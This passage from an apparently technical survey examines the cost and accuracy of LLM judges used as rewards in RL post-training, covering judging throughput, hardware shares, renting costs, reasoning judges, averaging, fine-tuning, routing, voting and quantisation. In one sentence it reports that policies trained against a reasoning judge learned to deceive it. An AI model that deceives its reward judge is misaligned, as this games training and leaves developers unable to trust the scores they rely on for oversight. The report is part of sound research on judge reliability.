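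Both online Apertus runs finished in under 12 hours, so the judges averaged at least 67 verdicts a second for the smaller model and 45 for the larger. The offline stage needed far more requests, which would have taken a little over four days at 67 a second, but no training run was waiting for them.

Judging each rollout once is practical even in much larger runs. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, cites a model called Beam, which was trained with reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 chips and produced over 100 million rollouts. At the Apertus rate, eight nodes would take 17 days to judge each of them once. Rollouts in such runs are often much longer, though, so judging them would take more time.

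### Scoring one aspect instead of four

Xu and colleagues cut online requests by three-quarters by scoring only helpfulness, one of the four aspects. To check whether this was safe, they looked at how closely the four aspect scores agreed on answers to 60,829 prompts. The answers came from a pool of 30 models, and Qwen3-235B-A22B rated them all.

Simple correlations would be misleading here, because a strong model gets high scores on every aspect and a hard prompt gets low ones. They therefore subtracted both effects first:

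$$\tilde{s}_{a,p,m} = s_{a,p,m} - \bar{s}_{a,p} - \bar{s}_{a,m} + \bar{s}_{a}$$

Here $s_{a,p,m}$ is the score on aspect $a$ for model $m$'s answer to prompt $p$. The other terms are the aspect's average scores for that prompt, for that model and overall. The correlations between aspects ranged from 0.75 to 0.85 before this correction and from 0.64 to 0.75 after it.

They also tested each aspect alone on three judge benchmarks. The last column is calculated from their results:

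| Aspect | Average correlation with the other three | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.70 | 77.5% | 76.1% | 79.3% | 77.6% |
| Honesty | 0.71 | 75.4% | 76.0% | 80.8% | 77.4% |
| Instruction following | 0.69 | 75.7% | 75.8% | 80.3% | 77.3% |
| Truthfulness | 0.68 | 76.0% | 75.9% | 81.6% | 77.8% |

Truthfulness had the highest average, but Xu and colleagues chose helpfulness, which came second, because truthfulness agreed least with the other aspects. The four averages are so close that the benchmarks give little reason to prefer any one aspect.

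The correlations are high, but ranking answers by helpfulness alone can still give a different order from ranking them by the full rubric. If the four scores vary by similar amounts, the published correlations imply a correlation of about 0.88 between helpfulness and the average of all four. If the scores are also normally distributed, the two rankings would disagree on about 16% of answer pairs.

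The four-aspect average may still be wrong in those cases. The same judge gave all four scores, so a mistaken impression of an answer probably affects all of them, and averaging can't remove it. Melikidze and colleagues got 74.4% on RewardBench 2 with the same family of judge and an average of four aspects, slightly below the 76.1% for helpfulness alone. The two tests may have differed in other ways.

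A bigger limitation is that the test used Qwen3-235B-A22B, while the online judge was Qwen3.6-27B, whose aspect scores may agree with one another more or less closely. Xu and colleagues also didn't compare a policy trained on helpfulness alone with one trained on all four aspects. The evidence is good enough to justify the shortcut when judging is a bottleneck, but a developer with spare judging capacity has no strong reason to take it.

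### Fewer criteria and fewer rollouts

Checklists offer more room for savings, because many criteria provide little information about a particular group of rollouts. If all eight rollouts are sure to pass a criterion, judging it gives the policy no training signal. Yazdani and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from a criterion's text, how hard the criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. The system judges the most informative criterion first, updates its estimate of each rollout's quality, and then picks the next criterion.

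When the judge checked half the criteria, requests on medical questions fell from 7,685 to 3,916 per step, and the median step took 24% less time. The policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained with ordinary GRPO and the full checklist, on average over four datasets. But the same method of estimating quality beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points when the judge checked every criterion, so halving the judging seems to have lost most of that gain. Each result comes from a single training run.

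Using fewer rollouts per prompt reduces generation as well as judging. Xu and colleagues used 8 per prompt instead of 12 for the larger Apertus model because generation at that size took so much compute. DPO loses fairly little from this reduction. If quality within a group is normally distributed, the best and worst of 8 rollouts are on average 2.85 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.26 for 12. Going from 8 to 12 therefore requires 50% more judgments and widens the gap by 14%.

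### Memory, arithmetic and traffic

A judge's size affects the resources each judgment needs in two ways, and the first is memory. In the usual 16-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so Qwen3-235B-A22B needs about 470 GB for its weights and Qwen3.6-27B needs about 54 GB. The nodes that trained Apertus each have four GH200 chips with 96 GB of fast memory per chip, so the smaller judge fits on one chip, but the larger one needs more than the 384 GB on a whole node.

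Xu and colleagues used four nodes for the larger judge. Two would have held the weights, but a judge also needs memory for the requests it is processing, and more memory lets it process more requests at once.

The second is arithmetic. A model does roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so the larger judge needs about 44 billion operations per token and the smaller one 54 billion. The larger judge therefore needs 19% fewer operations, even though it has almost nine times as many total parameters.

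In practice, traffic between chips uses up some of that advantage. In each layer, Qwen3-235B-A22B sends every token to 8 of 128 experts, which may be on different chips or nodes, and then collects the results. An H100 reads its own memory at about 3,350 GB a second. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the network between nodes in a comparable cluster at up to 50 GB a second. A dense model on a single chip has no such traffic.

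The larger judge is also harder to fit alongside a training run. The eight judging nodes of the smaller Apertus run could hold two copies of it, or up to 32 copies of Qwen3.6-27B, one per chip. If one node failed, the larger judge would lose half its capacity. A developer with only two or three spare nodes couldn't run it in this form.

However, a copy spread over four nodes can handle many more requests at once, so each verdict isn't necessarily four times as expensive. The fair comparison is verdicts per second per chip, which Xu and colleagues don't report for either model.

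Smaller mixture-of-experts judges can be very cheap to run. Qwen3-30B-A3B takes about 60 GB of memory, close to Qwen3.6-27B, but does about a ninth of the arithmetic per token. Storing weights with fewer bits reduces the memory they need, which is how GPT-oss 120B, with 117 billion parameters, fits on a single H100.

### One rating token or written reasoning

A judge that gives only a rating spends nearly all its time processing input. The offline judge for Apertus produced one token per request, a digit from 1 to 5. Yazdani and colleagues' medical requests averaged 1,137 tokens of input and 6 of output.

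Reading is efficient because the model processes all the input tokens together. It loads each weight from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic limits the speed. This suits a large mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token.

Writing is slower because each new token depends on the one before. Zhao and colleagues model the time for one round of writing, in which every verdict in progress gains one token, as

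$$\tau = A\,N_{\text{token}} + \max(B,\; C\,N_{\text{seq}}) + D$$

The first term is the time to look back over all the text so far, which totals $N_{\text{token}}$ tokens. $B$ is the time to load the weights, $C\,N_{\text{seq}}$ is the time to do the arithmetic for $N_{\text{seq}}$ verdicts in progress, and $D$ is a fixed overhead. With few verdicts in progress, loading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so the chips are mostly waiting for memory.

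A mixture-of-experts model is at a disadvantage here because each verdict uses only a few experts in each layer, but different verdicts use different ones. If the router chose experts evenly, 64 verdicts in progress would use about 98% of the experts in Qwen3-235B-A22B, so each round would load almost all of the 470 GB of weights. At an H100's nominal speeds, a dense judge needs about 300 verdicts in progress before arithmetic becomes the limit. Qwen3-235B-A22B needs about 3,150, and there may not be enough memory for that many long verdicts.

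This helps explain why reasoning is so expensive. When Melikidze and colleagues let the same model reason before rating, its speed fell about fifteenfold.

The order of the prompt also affects how much text the judge has to process. Many servers can store their work on the start of a prompt and reuse it for other requests that start the same way. Apertus's judge prompt puts the rubric first, then the user's question, then the answer. With one aspect, all 12 rollouts for a question can share the work on everything before the answer. With four aspects, the rubrics differ near the start, so the judge has to process each answer four times.

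For checklists, it is better to put the answer first and the criterion last, as Yazdani and colleagues did, so that 30 requests can share the same answer. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also splits its prompt just before the rubric items so that the earlier part can be reused, and puts up to three criteria in each call. Since wording and order can change a judge's verdicts, a developer should recheck the judge's accuracy after rearranging the prompt.

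### When training waits for the judge

Each online update has to wait for its scores, so a slow judge leaves the training chips idle. In Yazdani and colleagues' medical run, the median step took 2,274 seconds. Judging took 1,451 seconds (64%), generation took 460, and the policy update took 107.

The judge in that run was GPT-5.5, accessed over the internet with at most eight requests at a time. Each request took about 1.5 seconds, so the delay came more from the limit on simultaneous requests than from slow verdicts. Raising the limit to 64 could in principle have cut judging to about three minutes. But the provider's rate limits had already blocked 739 attempts in one measured step, so the increase might not have helped much.

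A developer who runs the judge locally can shorten the wait by giving it more nodes, but those nodes are then idle for the rest of the step. Suppose $T$ nodes train and $J$ nodes judge, the rest of the step takes $t$ seconds, and a single node would need $c$ seconds to score all the rollouts. Each step then uses

$$(T + J)\left(t + \frac{c}{J}\right)$$

node-seconds, which is lowest when

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{T\,c}{t}}$$

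For example, a run might have 16 training nodes and steps that each need 120 node-seconds of judging and 30 seconds for everything else. Eight judging nodes would use the fewest node-seconds, 1,080 per step, with each step taking 45 seconds. Four or sixteen judging nodes would each use 1,200, so the exact number isn't critical. But if each verdict took four times as much work, the best choice would be 16 judging nodes, and each step would use 1,920 node-seconds, 78% more.

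The formula also shows why a run with a larger policy can use a smaller share of its hardware for judging. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus run had eight times as many training nodes as the smaller one, a third more rollouts per step, and steps about twice as long if the two runs took similar times. From these figures, the formula predicts 2.3 times as many judging nodes. Xu and colleagues used twice as many, 16 instead of 8, and the judge's share of the nodes fell from 33% to 11%.

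### Overlapping judging with generation

Rollouts differ in length, so the judge can start scoring the short ones while the policy is still generating the long ones. *Part II* (2025) describes ROLL Flash, a training system that does this by tracking each rollout separately instead of waiting for the whole batch. Pointwise judging suits this approach because it can score each rollout as soon as it is finished, while pairwise judging has to wait for two.

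Overlapping generation and judging saves at most the duration of the shorter stage. In Yazdani and colleagues' medical run, that was the 460 seconds of generation, about 20% of the step. When judging is much slower than generation, shortening the step substantially requires fewer requests, a faster judge or more hardware.

For software agents, judging can start before a rollout ends. *SeekJudge* (2026) scores agents that operate a computer through its screen. The policy's chips are idle while the computer carries out each action, and the judge uses that time to process the steps so far. Only the judge's final stage has to wait for the end of the rollout.

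But putting the judge on separate chips can slow training. In *StageBreaker* (2026), a study of video models, scoring on dedicated chips slowed training by 20% to 29%, even though the judge started scoring each video as soon as it was ready. The update still had to wait for the last score, and the dedicated chips could do nothing else in the meantime.

Sharing chips between the policy and the judge avoids this idle time but causes other delays. *RollPacker* (2025) puts both models on the same chips, which leaves so little memory that at least half the judge's weights may have to stay in ordinary computer memory. The system copies these weights to the chips one layer at a time during judging, which adds substantial overhead. That overhead would be a serious problem for a judge with 470 GB of weights.

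Zhao and colleagues built a system that moves chips between generation, judging and training as the workload changes. It processed 1.50 to 1.95 times as many tokens per second as a set-up with separate chips for each task, and 1.81 to 2.05 times as many as one in which all the chips switched tasks together. Switching a chip to a new task took about one second for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and about nine seconds for a 122-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts judge. In one comparison, the policy reached the same results in about 30 hours instead of more than 50.

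Part of the gain over switching together came from allowing training on rollouts from a slightly older version of the policy. The set-up with separate chips also allowed this. Using older rollouts keeps the chips busy, but the policy learns from slightly outdated samples.

### How much hardware judges get

Few training reports say how much of the hardware the judge used. Where they do, the share is often between a fifth and a half:

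| Run | Policy | Judge | Judge's hardware | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Apertus 8B | Qwen3.6-27B | 8 of 24 nodes | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | Apertus 70B | Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 144 nodes | 11% |
| Liu and colleagues | 4B to 8B | Qwen3 with reasoning | 4 of 8 nodes | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GLM-Z1-9B | 8 of 32 chips | 25% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 32 chips | 38% |
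| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 of 64 chips | 25% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 32 of 128 chips | 25% |

Zhao and colleagues' figures are for their set-up with separate chips, which they tuned for speed. Their judges reason before scoring, which is probably why a model with only 3 billion active parameters needed as many chips as the 7-billion-parameter policy did for generation.

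Two smaller projects show how much computing a judge adds. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) ran GPT-oss 120B as the judge on one of five chips. Training took 11.7 hours, compared with 8.8 hours on four chips without a judge. The paper reports this as a 33% increase in time, but with the extra chip included, chip-hours rose by 66%, from 35 to 59. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), a system for checking factual claims, a 32-billion-parameter judge used one of two chips for 120 hours.

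Published compute totals can also leave out the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reports 1,415 node-hours, but this covers only training the policies. The judges ran elsewhere, some of them on other companies' servers.

### Renting a judge by the token

A developer can also pay a provider for each token instead of running the judge. For the smaller Apertus run, suppose each request had 1,500 tokens of input, including the rubric. The 2.9 million requests would then contain about 4.4 billion tokens. The table uses the prices that Norman and colleagues listed in April 2026, which may since have changed:

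| Rented judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost with one rating token | Cost with 1,000 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | $0.15 / $0.60 | $660 | $2,400 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $0.60 / $3.00 | $2,600 | $11,400 |

GPT-oss 120B reasons by default, so its cost would probably be closer to the second figure. Judging four aspects would quadruple every figure, unless the provider discounted repeated input.

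Xu and colleagues' own judge used 32 chips for up to 12 hours, or up to 384 chip-hours. Running it would be cheaper than renting Kimi K2.5 for single ratings if a chip cost less than about $6.80 an hour. For GPT-oss 120B, the break-even price is about $1.70 an hour for single ratings and $6.30 with reasoning.

These figures depend on how fully the judge uses its chips. Under the same assumption about input length, Qwen3.6-27B used about 17% of the chips' nominal arithmetic speed on average. If better scheduling had raised this to 34%, the same judging would have needed half as many chip-hours, and the break-even prices would have doubled.

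Renting therefore makes most sense for short or irregular runs, where a developer's own judge would often be idle, and for very large judges that the developer has no room for. Running the judge locally makes more sense for a long run with steady demand. It also lets the developer compute expected ratings, which require the probabilities of the rating tokens. Some providers don't supply those probabilities.

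## When can a cheaper judge, or several judges together, do the work?

A cheaper judge can often match a larger one's benchmark accuracy if it reasons before its verdict, averages several ratings, or passes unfamiliar cases to a stronger judge. A majority vote among strong judges helps much less, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Most of the evidence is about benchmark accuracy. Only the study of passing cases to a stronger judge also trained policies.

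### Small judges that reason first

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench. These models can answer directly or reason first. The study also gave the direct version several kinds of help. The table shows results for the largest model, averaged over RewardBench's four categories:

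| Method | Accuracy | Gain | Arithmetic per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 79.1% | – | 1.0× |
| Three direct verdicts combined | 80.0% | 0.9 | 3.0× |
| Seven worked examples in the prompt | 83.6% | 4.5 | 8.2× |
| Rubric for the type of question | 84.0% | 4.9 | 1.3× |
| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 6.2 | 1.4× |
| Reasoning first | 89.7% | 10.5 | 1.8× |

The seven examples require 4.5 times as much computation as reasoning and yield less than half the gain. They may require less on a server that reuses its computation for the shared start of the prompts. The figure for reference answers doesn't include the work of writing them.

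Reasoning helped most in RewardBench's reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1%, and on the hard chat questions, where it rose from 60.1% to 78.8%. On safety questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 84.2% to 87.7%, while a rubric raised it to 95.3%. The smallest model scored below 50% on hard chat and safety questions even when it reasoned, so it would be a poor judge with or without reasoning.

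The 1.8× in the table covers only arithmetic, and written reasoning slows a judge by much more than that. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with judges trained to work both with and without written reasoning. On one consumer graphics card, its 8-billion-parameter judge took 16 minutes 52 seconds to assess 1,000 samples with written reasoning, and 1 minute 19 seconds when it gave only the verdict. The verdict-only mode was 12.8 times faster, close to the fifteenfold difference that Melikidze and colleagues found with a much larger judge. Yang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as marginal, but their main results don't give the faster mode's accuracy.

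The same measurements suggest that a small judge that reasons can take longer than a larger one that doesn't. The 2-billion-parameter version took 4 minutes 5 seconds with reasoning, about three times as long as the 8-billion-parameter version without it. In Jayarao and colleagues' results, the 4-billion-parameter model without reasoning scored 79.1%, slightly more than the 77.9% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with reasoning. When time is the main constraint and the larger model fits in memory, using it without reasoning may be better.

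Stronger judges also gain less from reasoning. In *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judging agents that operate computers, extra reasoning added a few points to the weakest judge compared and almost nothing to the best. But higher accuracy doesn't make a reasoning judge safe to optimise against, since the policies Liu and colleagues trained against one learned to deceive it.

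### Clearer criteria and averaged ratings

*An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2* (Lail, 2026) compared ways to improve GPT-5.4 and its cheaper versions, mini and nano, without any training. For each answer, the judge wrote a short explanation and gave a rating from 1 to 10, with its separate reasoning mode turned off. One technique added a one-sentence instruction to the prompt for each category. The instruction for mathematics was to focus on whether the steps and the final answer were correct. Another sampled eight ratings and averaged them.

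| Judge | One rating | Average of eight | Average of eight, with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% (1.0×) | 81.5% (5.0×) | 83.6% (5.3×) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% (1.2×) | 81.5% (1.2×) |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% (0.1×) | 71.4% (0.4×) | – |

The figures in brackets are costs relative to one GPT-5.4 rating of each answer. Eight ratings cost only five times as much as one because the provider charges for the input once. The first three ratings gave about two-thirds of the benefit.

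The added sentence alone raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 74.7% and increased its cost by only a tenth. Part of this gain may come from telling the judge how the benchmark is marked. With the safety sentence, for example, the judge checks whether the answer appropriately refuses harmful requests, which is also what the safety category tests. A developer can add such sentences in training too, as long as the program can identify each prompt's category.

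The gain from averaging is harder to interpret, because Lail counted every tie as an error. Averaging reduced the number of ties from 353 to 77, out of about 1,730 prompts. If every tie was between the good answer and one other, breaking ties at random would pick the good answer half the time, and averaging would gain only about 1.8 points instead of 9.8. The real gain is probably in between, since some ties would have involved three answers or left out the good one.

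Fewer ties are still useful in training, but there may be a cheaper way to get them than sampling many ratings. The average of many sampled ratings approaches the judge's expected rating. If the judge rates without explaining, that expected rating can be calculated from its token probabilities in one request. Sampling has an extra benefit when the judge explains before rating, because each rating follows a different explanation.

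### Judges trained for the task

Fine-tuning can make a small judge competitive with much larger general models. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B and raised its agreement with human labels on one test set from 69.6% to 76.8%, while Qwen2.5-72B reached 72.8%. On RewardBench the gain was smaller, from 82.1% to 84.8%. The larger models in this comparison are fairly old, so current ones would probably be harder to beat.

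Sun and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts judge, OS-Shepherd-35B-A3B, on about 100,000 judgments from stronger models. It scored 85.6% on their benchmark, compared with 89.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the 27 general models. The gap was wider on a subset of hard cases, where OS-Shepherd scored 62.7% and Opus scored 69.7%. Sun and colleagues estimate that their judges cost 30 to 60 times less than frontier models.

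A fine-tuned judge can also go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with olympiad-style mathematics problems in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They sorted nine models into a weak group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a strong group, which solved 42% to 50%. The strong models were also mostly newer. Each test pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same model, and a judge got credit only if it picked the right answer in both orders of presentation.

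They trained judges on answers from the weak group and tested them on answers from both groups. All nine combinations of model and training method did worse on the strong group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The table shows the three judges trained with DPO. The last column is calculated from the published differences:

| Judge | Change from weak to strong answers | Gain from training on strong answers instead | Gain from further training on strong answers |
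|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.5 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-24B | −3.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

Both kinds of retraining more than recovered the loss for two of the judges, while further training recovered about two-thirds of it for Llama. The paper's text gives Mistral-24B a gain of 7.6 points from training on strong answers, but its charts show 4.4. Retraining also has little downside, because judges trained on strong answers did nearly as well on the weak group's answers as judges trained on the weak group's answers.

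In 17 of 18 tests, the judges scored 2.1 to 10.2 points lower on questions that were not in their training data than on new answers to familiar questions. The largest judge's score generally dropped the most.

These results matter both within a single training run and between model generations. A policy that improves during training becomes stronger than the model whose answers trained the judge. The problem with new questions is easier to avoid, because the developer usually knows the training prompts in advance and can add some of them, with labelled answers, to the judge's training data.

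### Sending only unfamiliar pairs to a strong judge

Another option is to use a fast model for most comparisons and a strong judge for the rest. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built such a system and used it in training. Their fast model is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 6,766 pairs of answers with human preferences. Their strong judge is DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers. For each pair of rollouts, the system works as follows:

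1. The fast model reads the prompt and both answers and summarises them as a vector $\phi$. From this it computes a number $g$, which is positive if the first answer seems better.
2. It also computes its uncertainty:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\, \phi^{\top} \Sigma\, \phi}$$

3. If $u$ is below a threshold, the system uses $g/u$ as the difference in reward between the two answers.
4. If $u$ is above the threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the answers. Its verdict becomes a large positive difference, an equally large negative one, or zero for a tie.
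5. The advantage of rollout $i$ is its average difference from the other rollouts in its group, where $\tilde{p}_{ij}$ is the difference from step 3 or 4:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \tilde{p}_{ij}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ summarises the fast model's training data, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. The uncertainty is close to 1 for pairs that resemble the training data and higher for unfamiliar ones. It is designed not to depend on how close the two answers are in quality, because a stronger judge can't add much when they are equally good.

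The table compares this method with sending the same number of pairs at random. The times are for the uncertainty method:

| Benchmark | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
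| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

Sending somewhat under half of the pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave 86% of the possible gain on RewardBench and 69% on RM-Bench, and took a little over half the time. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs than on random ones, so the method saves less time than it saves calls. It still beats random selection at equal time. On RewardBench, it reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, while random selection reached 89.1% in 541 seconds.

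Xu, Lu and colleagues then trained policies on about 20,000 prompts, with four rollouts for each. The scores are percentage win rates on two chat benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for answer length:

| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Arena-Hard, uncertain pairs | Arena-Hard, random pairs | AlpacaEval 2, uncertain pairs | AlpacaEval 2, random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.1 | 28.1 | 25.40 | 25.40 |
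| About 6.5% | 28.9 | 26.5 | 26.28 | 25.70 |
| About 9% | 28.9 | 27.7 | 26.34 | 25.14 |
| About 18% | 29.8 | 28.5 | 26.45 | 25.98 |

Before training, the policy scored 24.5 on Arena-Hard and 22.31 on AlpacaEval 2, so most of the improvement came from the fast model alone. Choosing uncertain pairs beat choosing random ones in all six comparisons on these two benchmarks, but the gains were small, and results on a third benchmark, MT-Bench, were mixed. Chance could explain a difference of a point or two, and two of the policies trained with random selection did worse on Arena-Hard than the one trained without DeepSeek-R1. The experiment didn't include a policy trained with DeepSeek-R1 judging every pair, so it doesn't show how much of that judge's benefit the method keeps.

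The run had about 117,000 pairs, of which at most 21,363 went to DeepSeek-R1. Suppose a strong judge costs $0.004 per pair and a fast model costs $0.0001. Sending every pair to the strong judge would cost about $470. Using the fast model on every pair and the strong judge on only those 21,363 would cost about $97, or 79% less.

The comparison changes if the strong judge can score rollouts one at a time. A group of $G$ rollouts contains $G(G-1)/2$ pairs, so sending a share $s$ of them takes fewer strong calls than scoring each rollout once only if

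$$s < \frac{2}{G-1}$$

The limit is 67% with four rollouts, 29% with eight and 18% with twelve. The smaller Apertus model used twelve rollouts per prompt, so sending 18% of pairs would have taken about as many calls as rating each rollout separately. Routing pairs therefore suits small groups or judges that compare answers much better than they rate them.

The signal that triggers the second opinion also matters. Lail sent answers from GPT-5.4 mini to the full model when mini's ratings varied a lot, but that variation correlated only weakly with correctness (−0.13). A version that used the variation to decide how many full-model ratings to request scored 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost. Averaging eight ratings from mini scored higher at 1.2 times the baseline cost.

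Sometimes a simple rule for choosing which answers the larger judge checks works as well as a more complex one. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) used a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model to choose among 32 answers and an 8-billion-parameter one to check close calls. Checking a quarter of the comparisons recovered 84% of the accuracy gap between the two models, at an estimated 52% lower cost than using the larger one throughout. But a plain top-k rule, which selected answers for checking by the small model's ranking alone, did as well or better at every budget. A developer preparing DPO pairs could try having a large judge score only the few answers a small judge ranks highest and the few it ranks lowest.

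### Why votes add so little

A vote among three judges should help a great deal if their errors are independent. If each is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

In practice, a majority vote of three judges adds little accuracy. Sun and colleagues tested judges on 1,019 recorded attempts at computer tasks, which people had labeled as successes or failures. The three best judges each scored between 89% and 90%, and their majority vote beat the best single judge by only about one percentage point, at several times the cost. If their errors were independent, three judges with 89.5% accuracy would reach 97% by majority vote.

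A vote can't remove an error that most of the judges share, and these judges make mistakes on the same recordings. Cohen's kappa between pairs of top judges was about 0.71. Two judges with 88% accuracy and independent errors would have a kappa of about 0.58, so the judges agree more than their accuracy alone would predict. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task as a success.

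Sun and colleagues also report that at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of the recordings. This is weak evidence that combining the judges differently would greatly improve accuracy, because with only two possible verdicts, one judge is right whenever two disagree. A pool with one judge that passes every recording and another that fails every recording would score 100%.

Running the same judge several times has a similar problem. At a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness, rerunning a judge changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. Averaging several runs reduces the noise these changes add to the reward, but it can't correct errors the judge makes every time.

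For *LIFESEARCH*, a benchmark for research agents, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran 11 judge configurations three times each on 402 criteria that people had labelled as pass or fail. Taking the majority of the three verdicts changed accuracy by between −0.25 and +0.42 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with high reasoning was the least consistent configuration, with verdicts that differed between runs on about 35 criteria. The published scores imply that the majority did little better than chance on these, getting about 20 right and about 15 wrong.

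These results don't contradict the large gain that Lail found from averaging. Ratings from 1 to 10 often tie, and averaging several of them can break those ties, while a pass-or-fail vote only keeps the verdict the judge gives most often.

Several judges can still help filter data. To build the training set for OS-Shepherd, Sun and colleagues kept only the recordings on which strong judges largely agreed, about 85% of those judged. A developer preparing offline DPO data could likewise drop pairs on which judges disagree. This removes some wrong labels, but also many of the close cases that a policy could learn the most from.

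### Serving a large judge at lower precision

A developer can also make a large judge cheaper to run by quantising it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. At 8 bits per weight, the weights of Qwen3-235B-A22B would take up about 235 GB instead of 470 GB and would fit on one four-chip Apertus node. At 4 bits, they would take up about 118 GB and fit on two chips.

Few studies have measured how quantisation changes a judge's verdicts. The most relevant, by Shewale and colleagues, covers eight reward models and three prompted judges at 4 bits. Quantisation changed 1.1% to 12.3% of the reward models' choices on RewardBench, often with little effect on accuracy. In one case, 119 of 2,985 choices changed, but accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points because 60 became wrong and 59 became right. Models with 8 billion parameters changed 1.1% to 1.6% of their choices, while the smallest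 models changed 6.8% to 12.3%.

The prompted judges were less stable. Qwen2.5-7B changed 6.4% of its verdicts with almost no change in accuracy, Mistral-7B changed 8.0%, and Qwen2.5-3B changed 37.6%. All three are small, so these figures are weak evidence about a judge with hundreds of billions of parameters.

For reward models, a simple formula roughly predicts which choices will change:

$$P(\text{change}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

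Here $m$ is the difference between the two scores at full precision, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error that quantisation adds to it. A verdict has a 16% chance of changing when $m$ is one $\sigma$, and about a 2% chance when $m$ is two $\sigma$. Rollouts from a single policy often have close scores, so more verdicts would probably change in training than on RewardBench. The formula underestimates how often verdicts change for some prompted judges.

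*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) tested larger models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 2,400 multiple-choice decisions. These models weren't judges, but the task is similar to choosing between two answers. Storing weights in 8 bits changed 0.9% to 2.1% of decisions, and storing them in 4 bits changed 3.5% to 5.8%. Restarting the server, switching software or changing the batch size changed at most 0.9%. Storing weights in 8 bits therefore had a smaller effect than rerunning judges with sampling, which changed 6% to 9% of verdicts in Sun and colleagues' tests.

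However, quantisation errors may do more harm than sampling noise of the same size, because the same error can recur whenever a similar answer appears. Shewale and colleagues tested reward models on 1,260 mathematics problems with wrong but persuasive solutions. One 4-bit method made every model below 8 billion parameters easier to fool, changing 146 choices from right to wrong and 54 from wrong to right. Another method had the opposite effect on a different model family, so a developer has to test the exact version that will run. Neither study trained a policy with a quantised judge.

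Developers who rent a judge may not know how the provider serves it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) warns that fixing a judge's version is not enough if requests can go to different providers. Even with the provider fixed and the temperature at 0, the paper's judges agreed with their own earlier grades at rates from 0.41 to 1.00.

### When each option beats a larger judge

The fair comparison is with the best judge that the same hardware or money could buy, after giving that judge a clear rubric too. On that basis:

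- Reasoning is worth using when memory is scarcer than time, as in offline judging on a single node. Online, a larger judge that answers directly may be both faster and more accurate.
- Averaging a small judge's ratings pays when many ratings tie and the larger judge costs several times as much per request. It can't fix steady disagreements. GPT-5.4 mini and the full model still chose different winners on 21% of prompts after eight ratings each.
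- A fine-tuned judge makes sense for long or repeated runs on known prompts, provided the developer can label answers as strong as the policy's and retrain the judge as the policy improves.
- Routing works when groups are small and the fast model's uncertainty identifies its errors.
- A vote is worth its cost only if the judges make different mistakes on the policy's own rollouts. Otherwise, the money is better spent on the best single judge.
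- Quantisation is the natural choice when the larger judge is clearly better but doesn't fit. It is safer to try 8 bits before 4, and to count changed verdicts on close pairs instead of relying on benchmark accuracy.
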